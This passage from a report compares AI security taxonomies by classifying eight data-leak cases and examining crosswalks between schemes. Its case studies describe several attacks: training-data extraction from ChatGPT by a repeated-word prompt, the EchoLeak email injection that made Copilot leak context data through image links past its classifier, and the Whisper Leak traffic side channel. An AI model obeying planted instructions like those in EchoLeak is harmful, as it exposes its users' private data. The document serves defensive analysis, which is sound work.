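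The model's role in a vulnerability matters for repair, because a fix has to block the dangerous output while still letting the assistant look up a booking or show a picture. Ma and colleagues gave the vulnerabilities to 20 combinations of AI repair agents and models. Sixteen of them fixed no cases in at least one of three groups: database queries, tool use and unsafe display.

### Matching OWASP's risks to CWE entries

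Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched each risk in OWASP's 2025 list to at least one CWE entry, except misinformation, for which they found none. They compared how an attack enters a system, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses, and what results. They matched both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage to CWE-200, and weaknesses in embeddings to CWE-203 and CWE-208, which cover differences an outsider can observe.

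CWE-200 is an understandable match for OWASP's category because their names mean nearly the same thing. It is useful for finding related reading but should not be used to label vulnerabilities. Singh and colleagues write that exposure under CWE-200 typically results from misconfigured access controls and improper authentication, causes for which MITRE recommends other entries.

In one of their examples, an online shop's assistant summarises customers' orders, but the shop's software also sends it hidden details such as session identifiers, which a customer can persuade it to reveal. CWE-201, which covers sensitive information in sent data, describes this mistake more precisely because the software sent data the assistant did not need. A developer who read that label would know to remove the hidden fields.

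Singh and colleagues' argument is stronger for memorised training text. They point out that an attacker can extract it by asking questions, without breaking any access control. Most of MITRE's suggested alternatives to CWE-200 would therefore be wrong. If the developer should have removed the text before training, CWE-200 fits fairly well, because it covers failures to cleanse sensitive information. But if the developer was entitled to train on the text and the model retained too much of it, it is hard to identify a mistake in the code.

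## Eight leaks classified under each taxonomy

This section classifies the same eight cases under OWASP's 2026 list, the July 2026 release of ATLAS, NIST's AI 100-2, version 4 of the MIT repository, and CWE 5.0. The cases include attacks, accidents, a correct guess and a false statement. Using the same cases throughout makes differences between the schemes easier to see. For example, memorised training text is hard to place in CWE because the code may contain no mistake, but NIST's taxonomy has an entry for exactly this kind of leak.

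In most of these taxonomies, a case's main category is the one that best describes the leak itself. Secondary categories either describe how the leak happened or match the case less closely. CWE needs a different rule because MITRE asks people to cite the mistake that caused the leak first.

Few of the labels for these eight leaks are published. OWASP's 2026 appendix maps its categories to ATLAS and CWE, according to Invicti, but not to NIST AI 100-2 or the MIT repository. Because the appendix covers categories rather than incidents, readers cannot use it to determine where a particular leak belongs.

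### Training text from a repeated word

In November 2023, researchers extracted memorised training text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a word forever. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 list cites the attack under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the researchers extracted more than 10,000 unique examples from gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200.

ChatGPT soon began refusing requests to repeat a word forever. This blocked one way of extracting the memorized text but did not remove it from the model's weights. ChatGPT has long since moved to newer models.

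In ATLAS, the main label is LLM Data Leakage, and Exfiltration via AI Inference API is secondary. OWASP's 2025 disclosure entry links to the ATLAS sub-techniques for membership inference and model inversion, but neither sub-technique describes this attack well.

Under NIST's taxonomy, this leak is primarily training data extraction and secondarily membership inference. Under MIT's, the personal details in the extracted text belong in the privacy subdomain, 2.1.

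CWE-359 fits those details better than CWE-200. GCVE's *Exposure of Private Personal Information to an Unauthorized Actor* reproduces the entry, which covers products that do not properly prevent unauthorised people from accessing someone's private information. MITRE allows people to use CWE-359, unlike CWE-200, for real vulnerabilities, but GCVE counts only 359 records that cite it, about one for every 46 that cite CWE-200. CWE-359 still does not identify what the developer did wrong, and it does not apply to extracted text that contains nothing personal.

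### A file the user may not open

According to HackerDNA, most real leaks are more mundane than the repeated-word attack. Its example is a retrieval system that searches a drive too many people can access and returns a document that should never have been indexed. This is a common type of leak rather than one famous incident. For instance, an employee might ask a company's assistant how bonuses work and get an answer that quotes a letter about a colleague's salary.

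The main OWASP label is Sensitive Information Disclosure, where HackerDNA gives its example. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is secondary if the assistant found the letter by similarity search. Respan includes in that entry access controls that weren't designed to account for users' permissions. Excessive Agency also applies if the assistant searches with an account that can open more files than its job requires.

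The labels in ATLAS and NIST depend on why the employee asked. If the employee worded the question to obtain the letter, the leak is classified as LLM Data Leakage and Data from AI Services in ATLAS, and as context extraction in NIST's taxonomy. None of these labels applies if the employee only wanted to know about bonuses. NIST gives context extraction and training data extraction the same identifier, NISTAML.038, so a report that cites only the number could refer to a salary letter in a document store or to memorised text from the web.

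The CWE label depends on whether the employee could have opened the letter without the assistant. If not, the assistant's software failed to check permissions, and the label is missing authorization (CWE-862). If the drive was open to the whole company, a permission check would have passed. The mistake was in the drive's settings, which fits incorrect permission assignment for a critical resource (CWE-732), and the assistant only made the letter much easier to find. Adding a permission check to the assistant would fix only the first case.

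### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files. In the EchoLeak attack, an attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the model. When Copilot later retrieved the email, the instructions could make it leak data from its context window through the address of an image. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack needed only one email and no click from the victim. It got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its removal of suspicious links.

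Researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously.

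Reddy and Gujral call the flaw a prompt injection, Aim Labs called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", and OWASP's agentic list uses it as an example of goal hijacking. Microsoft's advisory called it "AI command injection" that lets an attacker "disclose information over a network". All four names describe how the attacker gains control, but only Microsoft's description also mentions the disclosure of data.

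The main OWASP label is Sensitive Information Disclosure, with Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling as causes. In ATLAS, LLM Response Rendering describes how the data gets out, and indirect prompt injection describes how the attacker triggers it. NIST's closest label for the result is compromising connected resources, because the attacker obtains private data that Copilot can open.

CWE-1427 is the best CWE label, since Copilot could not reliably tell the email's text from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's phrase "AI command injection" points to CWE-77, the broader entry above it. The CVE record, which GCVE reproduces, lists the product but no version number. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could fix the flaw without customers installing anything, so the record is mainly useful for informing people.

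### The ChatGPT caching bug

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to access cached user information.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the fault. The servers shared a pool of connections to the store. For each request, a server put a query into one queue, took the response from another, and returned the connection to the pool. If the request was cancelled after the query went in but before the response came out, the response stayed in the second queue.

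Suppose Ana opens her account page and the server cancels the request at the wrong moment. Ben's request then uses the same connection and receives Ana's details. Usually the leftover data is the wrong type for the new request, so Ben sees an error. But if Ben also asked for account details, Ana's look valid and the server displays them to him.

The problem became much worse at 1 a.m. that day, when OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information belonging to 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active. The information included names, email and payment addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and expiry dates, but never full card numbers. Some subscription emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that very few users' details had reached someone else.

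OpenAI gave the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that data from the store belongs to the person requesting it.

### Samsung's source code

In spring 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential semiconductor code into ChatGPT for help with debugging. In response, Samsung banned staff from using generative AI tools on company devices. OpenAI had no bug to patch, because ChatGPT had received and answered the messages normally.

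SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* classifies the Samsung leak as Sensitive Information Disclosure, along with two hypothetical leaks in which a chatbot shows a user part of someone else's contract and a developer finds private API keys in a public model. None of the three involves malware, phishing or a breached firewall, but the Samsung leak differs from the other two because the code was put into a model rather than exposed by one.

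### A correct guess and a false claim

A model can reveal something about a person without having a record of it. Suppose someone writes an anonymous post in German about commuting on a railway that hangs above a river. A reader pastes the post into a chatbot and asks where the writer lives. The chatbot correctly answers Wuppertal, a German city with a well-known suspended railway, although the writer never named the city and no database linked the writer to it.

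A model can also produce false information that looks like a leak. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about Ines Okafor, the invented patient from earlier examples. It replies that she lives in Leeds and has a conviction for fraud, but she has never lived there and has no criminal record. The employer may well believe it, especially if the chatbot adds a date and the name of a court.

Both examples are invented, but they describe ordinary replies that need no attack on the model.

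### Whisper Leak

Encryption hides what a chatbot and its user write to each other, but not how much data passes between them or when. Many chatbots stream their replies a few words at a time, so the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet depend partly on the text inside.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to infer the topics of users' prompts to 28 popular models. The attacker has to observe the network traffic, as an internet provider could, but does not have to break the encryption. Without reading the conversation, the attacker might learn that a customer had asked about a particular illness.

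Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) places the attack in a long tradition of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as power consumption. It also describes earlier work on language models by Weiss and colleagues, who in 2024 inferred the length of each token from packet sizes and could often reconstruct the reply. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and several other providers had introduced fixes by November 2025, but some vendors had not.

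### The eight cases in one table

The labels in bold come from published sources. OWASP applied its label to the repeated-word attack, HackerDNA to the over-shared drive, Reddy and Gujral to EchoLeak, and SC Media to Samsung. The other labels are judgements based on each scheme's definitions, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently. Each cell lists the main category first and any secondary ones after "also".

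| Case | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | MIT | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated word | **Sensitive Information Disclosure** | LLM Data Leakage; also Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Training data extraction; also membership inference | 2.1 Privacy | CWE-359, for personal details |
| 2. File the user may not open | **Sensitive Information Disclosure**; also Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Excessive Agency | If deliberate, LLM Data Leakage; also Data from AI Services | If deliberate, context extraction | 2.1 Privacy; also 2.2 Security | CWE-862 |
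| 3. EchoLeak | Sensitive Information Disclosure; also **Prompt Injection**, Improper Output Handling | LLM Response Rendering; also LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Compromising connected resources; also indirect prompt injection | 2.1 Privacy; also 2.2 Security | CWE-1427 |
| 4. Caching bug | Sensitive Information Disclosure | None | None | 2.1 Privacy; also 2.2 Security | CWE-226; also CWE-359 |
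| 5. Samsung | **Sensitive Information Disclosure**, but doubtful | None | None | 2.1 Privacy | None |
| 6. Writer's home city | Sensitive Information Disclosure, but doubtful | None | None, or misuse if the user got around a safeguard | 2.1 Privacy | None, or CWE-1426 if the reply broke the product's own policy |
| 7. False personal details | Misinformation | None | None | 3.1 False or misleading information | None clear |
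| 8. Whisper Leak | Sensitive Information Disclosure | None clear; Exfiltration via Cyber Means is closest | Privacy, with no exact narrower entry | 2.1 Privacy; also 2.2 Security | CWE-203; also CWE-208 |

The schemes differ least on EchoLeak, which involves an attacker, a flawed product, a model that misbehaves and real data at risk. Each of the last five cases lacks at least one of these four elements.

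### Accidents at OpenAI and Samsung

ATLAS excludes the caching bug because it covers only the actions of an adversary. A subscriber who clicked on "Manage my subscription" and saw a stranger's address was not trying to obtain it. NIST's taxonomy, which classifies attacks, excludes the bug for the same reason.

If the subscriber had noticed the bug and kept reloading the page to collect strangers' details, there would have been an adversary, but the case would still fit ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy poorly. Under ATLAS, it would probably count as conventional theft. NIST would probably leave it to other cybersecurity taxonomies, because the fault had nothing to do with how a model learns or responds.

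OWASP's list covers the case because, under its 2026 definition, disclosure occurs when an "LLM-integrated system" exposes the data, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ChatGPT's account page is part of such a system, even though the model does not write what appears on it.

The 2025 definition referred to exposure through the application's output. If that means the model's output, the definition would cover the conversation titles shown to the wrong people, because ChatGPT generates them, but not the credit card digits. It would be strange to call only the less sensitive part of the leak a disclosure, so the 2026 wording is an improvement.

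CWE classifies the caching bug well. CWE-226 covers sensitive information left in a resource before it is reused, as the answer was left in the connection. CWE-359 covers the result, the exposure of private personal information to an unauthorized actor. OpenAI's repairs correspond closely to the two labels. The patch dealt with the leftover data, and the additional ownership check would stop similar data from reaching the wrong user if something else went wrong.

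MIT's privacy subdomain includes "unexpected" sharing, so the bug belongs there too. The causal codes are less obvious, but "human, unintentional, post-deployment" is the better choice because a programmer's mistake caused the leak, not the model. Someone classifying the leak by what displayed the data might choose "AI" instead of "human", since ChatGPT is an AI system.

Whether the Samsung leak fits OWASP's typical case depends on the word "exposed". Pasting the code is only the first half of that case. The service must also expose the data later, which the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Sensitive information disclosure* says can happen through sharing, logs or misuse of context.

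There is a good argument for SC Media's broader use of the label. Samsung's code reached another company that Samsung had not authorised to receive it, and the engineers could not take it back. That is a disclosure in the ordinary sense, whether or not ChatGPT ever repeated any of the code.

In the Samsung leak, staff disclosed code to OpenAI by sending it to ChatGPT; ChatGPT did not disclose it to one of its users. If Samsung had signed a contract allowing engineers to send this code to OpenAI, the same message would have disclosed nothing to an unauthorised party, even though the software would have behaved identically. OWASP's LLM list covers risks in applications, so its disclosure entry fits this case less well than DSGAI03, the data security entry for unapproved tools.

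The Samsung leak doesn't fit CWE, because a CWE entry describes a fault in a product and ChatGPT had no relevant fault. A company could reasonably complain that its own software let staff send confidential files to any website, but that would be a criticism of the company's data controls, not of the chatbot. The leak fits MIT's subdomain, even though a person did the sharing, because the subdomain includes unauthorised sharing that causes a company to lose confidential intellectual property.

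### A home city that nobody had stored

MIT's scheme includes the Wuppertal case because it uses the word "inferring". The chatbot correctly worked out a fact that the writer had not agreed to reveal. It is less clear whether a city counts as sensitive information. For most people it does not, but it could for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

The OWASP definition is harder to apply because "exposes" suggests that the system already has some data and fails to protect it. Here the user supplied the post, and the chatbot combined it with general knowledge about railways. The chatbot had no stored record of the writer's address.

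The case may still count as a disclosure under the word "regulated", because data protection laws can apply to information about an identifiable person even if a company inferred it instead of collecting it. Whether the writer is identifiable would depend on the other posts and on the country's law. A security team should base its decision on "exposes", because the usual protections for stored data would not have stopped this reply. A privacy lawyer could give more weight to "regulated" and record a disclosure.

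CWE-359 has a similar problem because it is about information that people have "accessed", and there was nothing to access until the chatbot produced the answer. The consent part of its definition seems to fit better. It includes people who "do not have the implicit consent" of the person concerned, and the writer left out the city's name and probably did not want strangers to know it.

The leak could also be classified under CWE-1426 if the company's policy forbids its chatbot from working out where anonymous people live. If the software does not check replies for this, the product has failed to enforce that policy. A company without such a policy would have no weakness under that entry, even though the writer would lose just as much privacy.

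NIST's definition of a privacy compromise requires the disclosed information to be part of the system, and the writer's city was not. The case could count as misuse if the chatbot normally refused requests to identify a writer's city and the user got around the refusal. ATLAS has no clear label for the case because the user was using the chatbot to learn about somebody else, not attacking it.

A common way to test for leaks is to put invented secrets in a system and search its replies for them. That method would find memorised text and badly protected documents, but it would miss the Wuppertal case. To catch that kind of leak, a tester would have to give the model writing by people whose home cities are known, ask where they live, and count the correct answers. The writers would also have to consent, because inferring where they live without their permission is the harm being tested for.

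### Personal details that are false

The false claims about Okafor fall outside MIT's privacy subdomain because its definition uses the word "correctly". OWASP's list draws a matching line with the word "incorrect" in its 2026 definition of Misinformation. Taken together, the two definitions treat a false detail as misinformation and a true one as a possible disclosure.

The rule is harder to apply to a whole reply, because true and false details often appear together. Suppose the chatbot invents Okafor's conviction but gives her correct phone number. The conviction is misinformation and the number may be a disclosure, so the reply needs both labels. An investigator who checked only the conviction could miss a leak.

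The person best placed to label a chatbot's reply may also be unable to explain the label publicly. If a chatbot claims that Okafor takes warfarin and a journalist asks a clinic whether this is true, the clinic should not simply say that she doesn't, because that answer would disclose part of her medical record.

OWASP's Misinformation entry also requires the output to appear credible enough to influence a decision or action, so a claim that Okafor is 300 years old would not qualify. Respan explains that the danger arises when something downstream trusts the wrong answer. Here, that would be the manager at Okafor's prospective employer who reads about the conviction and rejects her application.

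This definition emphasizes the person who believes the claim. Okafor suffers the consequences, but the definition would apply equally if the chatbot had given the manager a false sales figure. A company that uses only OWASP's label could not separate false statements about people from other errors. It should record whether each false statement was about a person, since that person may need a correction.

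ATLAS and NIST have no label because nobody attacked the chatbot. CWE has no clear one either. CWE-1434 could apply if an engineer had chosen settings that made false answers unusually common. A single invented conviction would not show that, because models can produce false answers under sensible settings too.

### A conversation that the attacker never read

OWASP's change from "output" to "channel" in its definition affects how Whisper Leak is classified. The observer never reads the chatbot's reply, so a literal reading of the 2025 definition excludes the attack. Including it would require counting the packets that carry a reply as output, which stretches the term well beyond what most developers would check. The 2026 edition covers the attack because it counts timing and token length as channels, and Whisper Leak uses timing and packet sizes that reflect the length of the text.

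The earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues is harder to classify under the 2025 wording than Whisper Leak. It could often reconstruct the reply from the lengths of its tokens, so the attacker obtained the output without decrypting the packets. Whisper Leak uses the encrypted reply to infer only the topic of the user's prompt.

CWE fits Whisper Leak well because CWE-203 (Observable Discrepancy) and CWE-208 (Observable Timing Discrepancy) cover differences an outsider can observe, regardless of what the model wrote or whether anyone read it. CWE-203 should come first because the attack uses packet sizes as well as timing.

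MIT's word "inferring" also covers the attack, though the attacker's software makes the inference, not the chatbot. The inference must be made "correctly," however. If the software wrongly concludes that someone has asked about a crime, nobody has learned anything true about that person. The false suspicion could still harm them, but it would be classified with the invented conviction rather than with the leaks.

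ATLAS's main techniques for obtaining data from a model depend on "prompts" or "queries". An attacker may send queries in advance to learn what traffic about a topic looks like, but only watches the network while the victim uses the chatbot. Exfiltration via Cyber Means is broad enough to include this attack, but it does not describe the weakness that makes the attack possible. A team that tested only ATLAS's techniques for manipulating models would have little reason to inspect the size of its encrypted packets.

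NIST's taxonomy clearly covers the attacker's objective in Whisper Leak, which is to learn private information. The narrower entry on leaks from user interactions fits only partly. The secret is something the user told the model, but NIST describes that leak as a result of indirect prompt injection, and Whisper Leak involves no injected text.

NIST describes attackers by what they can control. During the victim's conversation, the observer in Whisper Leak does not control the training data, the queries, the outside resources or the model, so the top-level privacy class is the most accurate NIST label. For a more specific label, NIST would need to add a capability for attackers who can only watch.

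## Translating categories from one taxonomy to another

People often have to translate between taxonomies. A clinic's testers might report leaks as ATLAS techniques while its insurer asks about the OWASP Top 10. Translation works only if both schemes cover the threat, so the table rates five schemes on eight common threats. The ratings are judgements based on each scheme's definitions, and "full" means a scheme has categories for the usual forms of the threat. ATLAS and NIST include only attacks. This makes little difference for poisoning, which is nearly always deliberate, but it excludes the many disclosures that happen without an attack.

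| Threat | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | MIT | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Full | Partial: attacks only | Partial: attacks only, without ordinary break-ins | Full | Partial: only leaks that result from a fault in a product |
| Prompt injection | Full | Full | Full | Partial: one of many attacks in subdomain 2.2 | Partial: only badly built prompts |
| Poisoning | Full | Full | Full | Partial: one of many attacks in subdomain 2.2 | Partial: only a product's failure to check its data |
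| Supply chain | Full | Partial: attacks only | Partial: attacks only | Partial: no category of its own | Partial: a product's use of an untrusted component, but not the supplier's conduct |
| Resource exhaustion | Full | Partial: attacks only | Partial: attacks only | Partial: no category of its own | Full |
| Misinformation | Full | Partial: only if an attacker causes or exploits it | Partial: only if an attacker causes it | Full | Partial: only bad model settings |
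| Harmful content | Partial: jailbreaks, but not the content itself | Partial: jailbreaks, but not the content itself | Partial: only misuse that gets around a safeguard | Full | Partial: only a failure to check output against a policy |
| Excessive agency | Full | Partial: only if an attacker exploits it | Partial: only if an attacker exploits it | Partial: no category for excessive permissions | Partial: unnecessary privileges, but not too much autonomy |

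Chang and colleagues include a similar table in their report on Cisco's framework, with some harsher ratings, such as a "No" for both ATLAS and OWASP on content safety. Both schemes cover jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own restrictions, so the rating depends on whether covering a way to obtain harmful content counts as covering the content itself. The table has seven rows, including supply chain and life-cycle scope, but none for disclosure. It also gives Cisco's own framework a "Yes" in every row, so it is better evidence of what Cisco wanted to include than of how the schemes compare.

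Two taxonomies can both cover disclosure fully and still classify individual cases differently. For example, training a model on a patient's question without consent fits MIT's privacy subdomain but not OWASP's disclosure entry.

### Published crosswalks

The appendix of OWASP's 2026 list has a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. It covers nine frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and OWASP also mentions CWE and its own agentic Top 10. The appendix fixes the version of each framework, so a reader can check what each category meant at the time, but the ATLAS column started to go out of date with MITRE's next monthly release.

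OWASP's work on data security produced a much larger crosswalk. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads that work, also maintains the incident dataset published under the name emmanuelgjr. In April 2026, the crosswalk covered the 41 entries in OWASP's LLM, agentic and data security lists and still used the 2025 edition of the LLM list. By September, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) mapped 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks.

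Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* mostly maps threats to controls rather than to other threat categories. A control is a protective measure, such as a regular review of who can open which files. According to Junior, every file answers the question "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" One control can help against a dozen unrelated threats, so two threats that map to the same control may have nothing else in common. The files for ATLAS and CWE are closer to translations, because they map OWASP's entries to attack techniques and root causes.

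The crosswalk also has a web app that scores an organisation's coverage. Users select the frameworks they have implemented and see which risks remain. They can also upload test results as evidence. The highest tier, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so a clinic could in principle reach it without evidence for any disclosure entry.

The June 2025 guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues is more useful for translating labels because it maps attacks to attacks. It links eleven attack types, some with subtypes, to NIST's identifiers and ATLAS's techniques.

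### How the mappings treat disclosure

Kiribuchi and colleagues classify memorised training text under data extraction (NISTAML.038) in NIST's taxonomy and LLM Data Leakage in ATLAS. These categories fit text that a model repeats word for word better than membership inference and model inversion, the two ATLAS sub-techniques that OWASP linked to in 2025.

The mappings differ more on system prompts. Kiribuchi and colleagues put both NIST's prompt extraction and ATLAS's Extract LLM System Prompt under prompt injection, the method of attack. Singh and colleagues, who matched OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE, put system prompt leakage under CWE-200, the entry they also chose for sensitive information disclosure. A company that used both mappings could report the same stolen prompt as an injection in one document and as a disclosure in another.

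Translating from the NIST taxonomy to the guide's can also lose the fact that data leaked. Of the six NIST entries that correspond to the guide's prompt injection class, three are about obtaining information: prompt extraction, leaks from user interactions, and compromised connected resources. Another, misaligned outputs (NISTAML.027), is about making a model produce something its owner did not intend. Someone who has only the guide's label cannot tell whether the attacker obtained private information or made the model produce unintended output.

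Translating from the guide to NIST loses different details. Kiribuchi and colleagues separate attribute inference (working out a missing detail about someone in the training data), model inversion and data reconstruction, but all three map to NISTAML.032. If a tester translates "model inversion" to NISTAML.032, a colleague translating it back can't tell which of the three labels was the original.

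Some entries in the guide already need checking against newer releases. Kiribuchi and colleagues write that ATLAS does not show property inference, but the July 2026 release includes general characteristics of the training data under Infer Training Data Membership. They also use the name "Extract ML Model" for the sub-technique now called "Extract AI Model", but this is harmless because the identifier is the same.

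### Why two crosswalks cannot safely be chained

Joining a NIST-to-OWASP crosswalk with an OWASP-to-CWE crosswalk is an unreliable way to map NIST categories to CWE, because a row in a crosswalk often means only that two categories share some cases.

Take NIST's membership inference, OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure, and CWE-226, the entry for leftover data. OWASP's category shares cases with each of the other two:

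| Case | Membership inference | Sensitive Information Disclosure | CWE-226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a model's probabilities to learn that a hospital trained it on Ines Okafor's record | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reused connection shows a ChatGPT subscriber someone else's address | No | Yes | Yes |

Joining the rows would link membership inference to CWE-226. A hospital that relied on that link would clear leftover data from its connections. That is a good idea, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the attacker could still find out that the hospital had used Okafor's record.

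In set notation, where each letter stands for the cases in a category, A ∩ B and B ∩ C can both contain something while A ∩ C is empty. Knowing the size of the overlaps helps only if they are large compared with B. The smallest number of cases that A and C can share is

|A ∩ B| + |B ∩ C| − |B|

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 disclosures. They include nine of its ten membership inference attacks, and 900 of the 1,000 came from missing permission checks. Ninety percent of A is in B and 90 percent of B is in C, which sounds like a strong chain. But 9 + 900 − 1,000 is negative, so all nine attacks could be among the 100 disclosures that had another cause.

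Joining two mappings can produce a false match even when each mapping is defensible on its own. Kiribuchi and colleagues, for example, map both data extraction and prompt stealing to NISTAML.038, and they map data extraction to LLM Data Leakage in ATLAS. A program that joined their tables on the NIST number would therefore match prompt stealing with LLM Data Leakage. But their table of ATLAS techniques leaves prompt stealing blank, and they list it among the attacks that ATLAS does not show.

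Some mappings between categories can be safely chained. For example, if every leaked referral letter is a leaked health record, and every leaked health record is leaked personal data, then every leaked referral letter is leaked personal data. The table shows what follows from the most common combinations of mappings.

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is inside B | B is inside C | A is inside C |
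| They share some cases | B is inside C | They share some cases |
| A contains B | They share some cases | They share some cases |
| A is inside B | They share some cases | Nothing |
| A is inside B | B contains C | Nothing |
| They share some cases | They share some cases | Nothing |

A crosswalk has to state the type of each relationship before anyone can chain one relationship to another. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) does this for OWASP's separate list of web application risks, using a method based on a NIST report. For example, it labels the link between broken access control and continuous monitoring "Intersects With". This label means that the two are not equivalent, so a further link from continuous monitoring to another category would not establish a relationship between that category and broken access control.

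### Cisco's case for a single scheme

Teams would not need a crosswalk if they all used the same taxonomy. Chang and colleagues designed Cisco's framework to cover attacks, harmful content and supply chains together, because attackers combine them. In their example, someone uses prompt injection to bypass a content filter while also stealing proprietary training data. A team with separate lists for security and safety might record only the bypass or only the theft. With one taxonomy, the team can also plan tests that combine security and safety, such as trying every jailbreak method against every type of harmful content.

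To help organisations warn each other about attacks, Chang and colleagues also propose extending STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, with fields that match the framework. Companies could then report AI attacks through systems they already use.

Disclosure is spread over at least six of the framework's 19 objectives. The examples below are interpretations of the entries' names.

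| Objective | Entries that can involve a leak | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication Compromise (OB-004) | Session Boundary Violation | An attacker reads another patient's conversation from a separate session |
| Data Privacy Violations (OB-008) | Membership Inference, Training Data Exposure, LLM Data Leakage, Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling, System LLM Prompt Leakage | Planted text makes the assistant email the diary to a stranger |
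| Model Theft / Extraction (OB-010) | API Query Stealing, Weight Reconstruction, Sensitive Data Reconstruction, Model Inversion | Someone reconstructs a patient's record from a model |
| Privilege Compromise (OB-014) | Credential Theft, Insufficient Access Controls | A user obtains the key to the booking system |
| Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content (OB-015) | Confidential Data, PII / PHI / PCI (personal, health and payment card data) | A reply includes a neighbour's diagnosis |
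| Surveillance (OB-016) | Logging Sensitive Conversations | Someone secretly records patients' questions |

Combining security and safety fills some gaps. Cisco's content categories include harmful output that does not result from an attack, so the daughter's appointment, which ATLAS and NIST leave out, fits under health data. The categories probably also cover the source code that Samsung's engineers pasted into ChatGPT, because Chang and colleagues apply them to what users type as well as to what models write, and one category includes any data "not meant for public release or disclosure".

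However, most of the overlap between taxonomies also occurs within Cisco's. Suppose someone phrases a question to obtain a neighbour's referral letter, and the search software returns it without checking permissions. The method is LLM Data Leakage, the cause is Insufficient Access Controls, and the content is health data, so the incident belongs under three objectives. The framework assigns each technique to one primary objective, but that assignment doesn't determine which technique an incident belongs to.

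Surprisingly, Sensitive Data Reconstruction and Model Inversion both fall under model theft, although NIST and ATLAS treat reconstructing training data separately from copying a model. A hospital that searched its incident records for "Data Privacy Violations" would miss an attack that reconstructed a patient's record, even though such an attack clearly violates the patient's privacy.

Numbers can also be inconsistent within a single taxonomy. The main text of Chang and colleagues' report uses OB-002 for data theft and OB-005 for system manipulation, but the appendix that lists the whole taxonomy uses them for Jailbreak and Persistence. Cisco keeps the latest version on its website, so a citation is clearer if it includes the objective's name and the date as well as its number.

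Moving the overlap inside one scheme still has an advantage, because one publisher can state how its categories relate and update them all at once. OWASP has no control over when MITRE changes ATLAS. Chang and colleagues have started to describe how categories relate by listing other objectives that particular techniques can support. For example, they note that prompt injection between agents can also lead to data theft. But an analyst who has to choose a label for the referral letter faces the same choice as before.

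### Different users need different units

The strongest reason to keep several schemes is that their users count different things. Suppose a clinic's search software lacks one permission check, three people exploit it, and 200 patients' letters leak. The developer has one weakness to fix, the security team has three attacks to investigate, and the privacy officer has 200 people to consider notifying. A unified scheme could give these staff a common vocabulary, but it would still have to record weaknesses, attacks and affected people separately, so it would look much like several taxonomies published together.

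OWASP's AI Exchange sorts threats along two dimensions, the asset at risk (such as training data or the model itself) and the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, Rob van der Veer founded the AI Exchange in 2022, and it became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025.

Classifying leaks by both asset and stage makes some distinctions clearer. An intruder could steal patients' letters from a server while developers are training a model, or a user could extract the same letters from the finished model by asking questions. A privacy officer can count these leaks together because they expose the same asset, while a developer can see from their different stages that securing the training server would prevent only the first. Some leaks still span two stages, such as when a model repeats a name that a developer should have removed before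 training.

In the AI Exchange, OWASP also separates the threats and controls for organisations that train or fine-tune a generative model from those for organisations that use one as it is. This should help a clinic that rents a ready-made model, since it can leave securing the original training to its supplier and focus on its own documents, prompts and logs.

### What "covers LLM02" meant in one study

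Translation errors matter most when someone uses a category as evidence of protection. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested which defences stop which of OWASP's 2025 risks. Only three of its 17 attack probes were for LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and each was an attempt to make the target reveal an invented credential.

The main targets were four small programs that imitated a chatbot. One had no defences. Another had a filter that refused prompts containing suspicious phrases. A third had only usage limits, which capped the length of replies, allowed just one model, and rejected requests beyond five a second from the same address. The last combined the filter and the limits, required a login to see the list of tools, and removed credentials and personal data from prompts and replies.

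The table shows how many responses contained evidence of each problem. One probe could produce several findings because the testing software sent it to several addresses on the target.

| OWASP 2025 risk | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure** | **3** | **9** | **9** | **0** | **0** |
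| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
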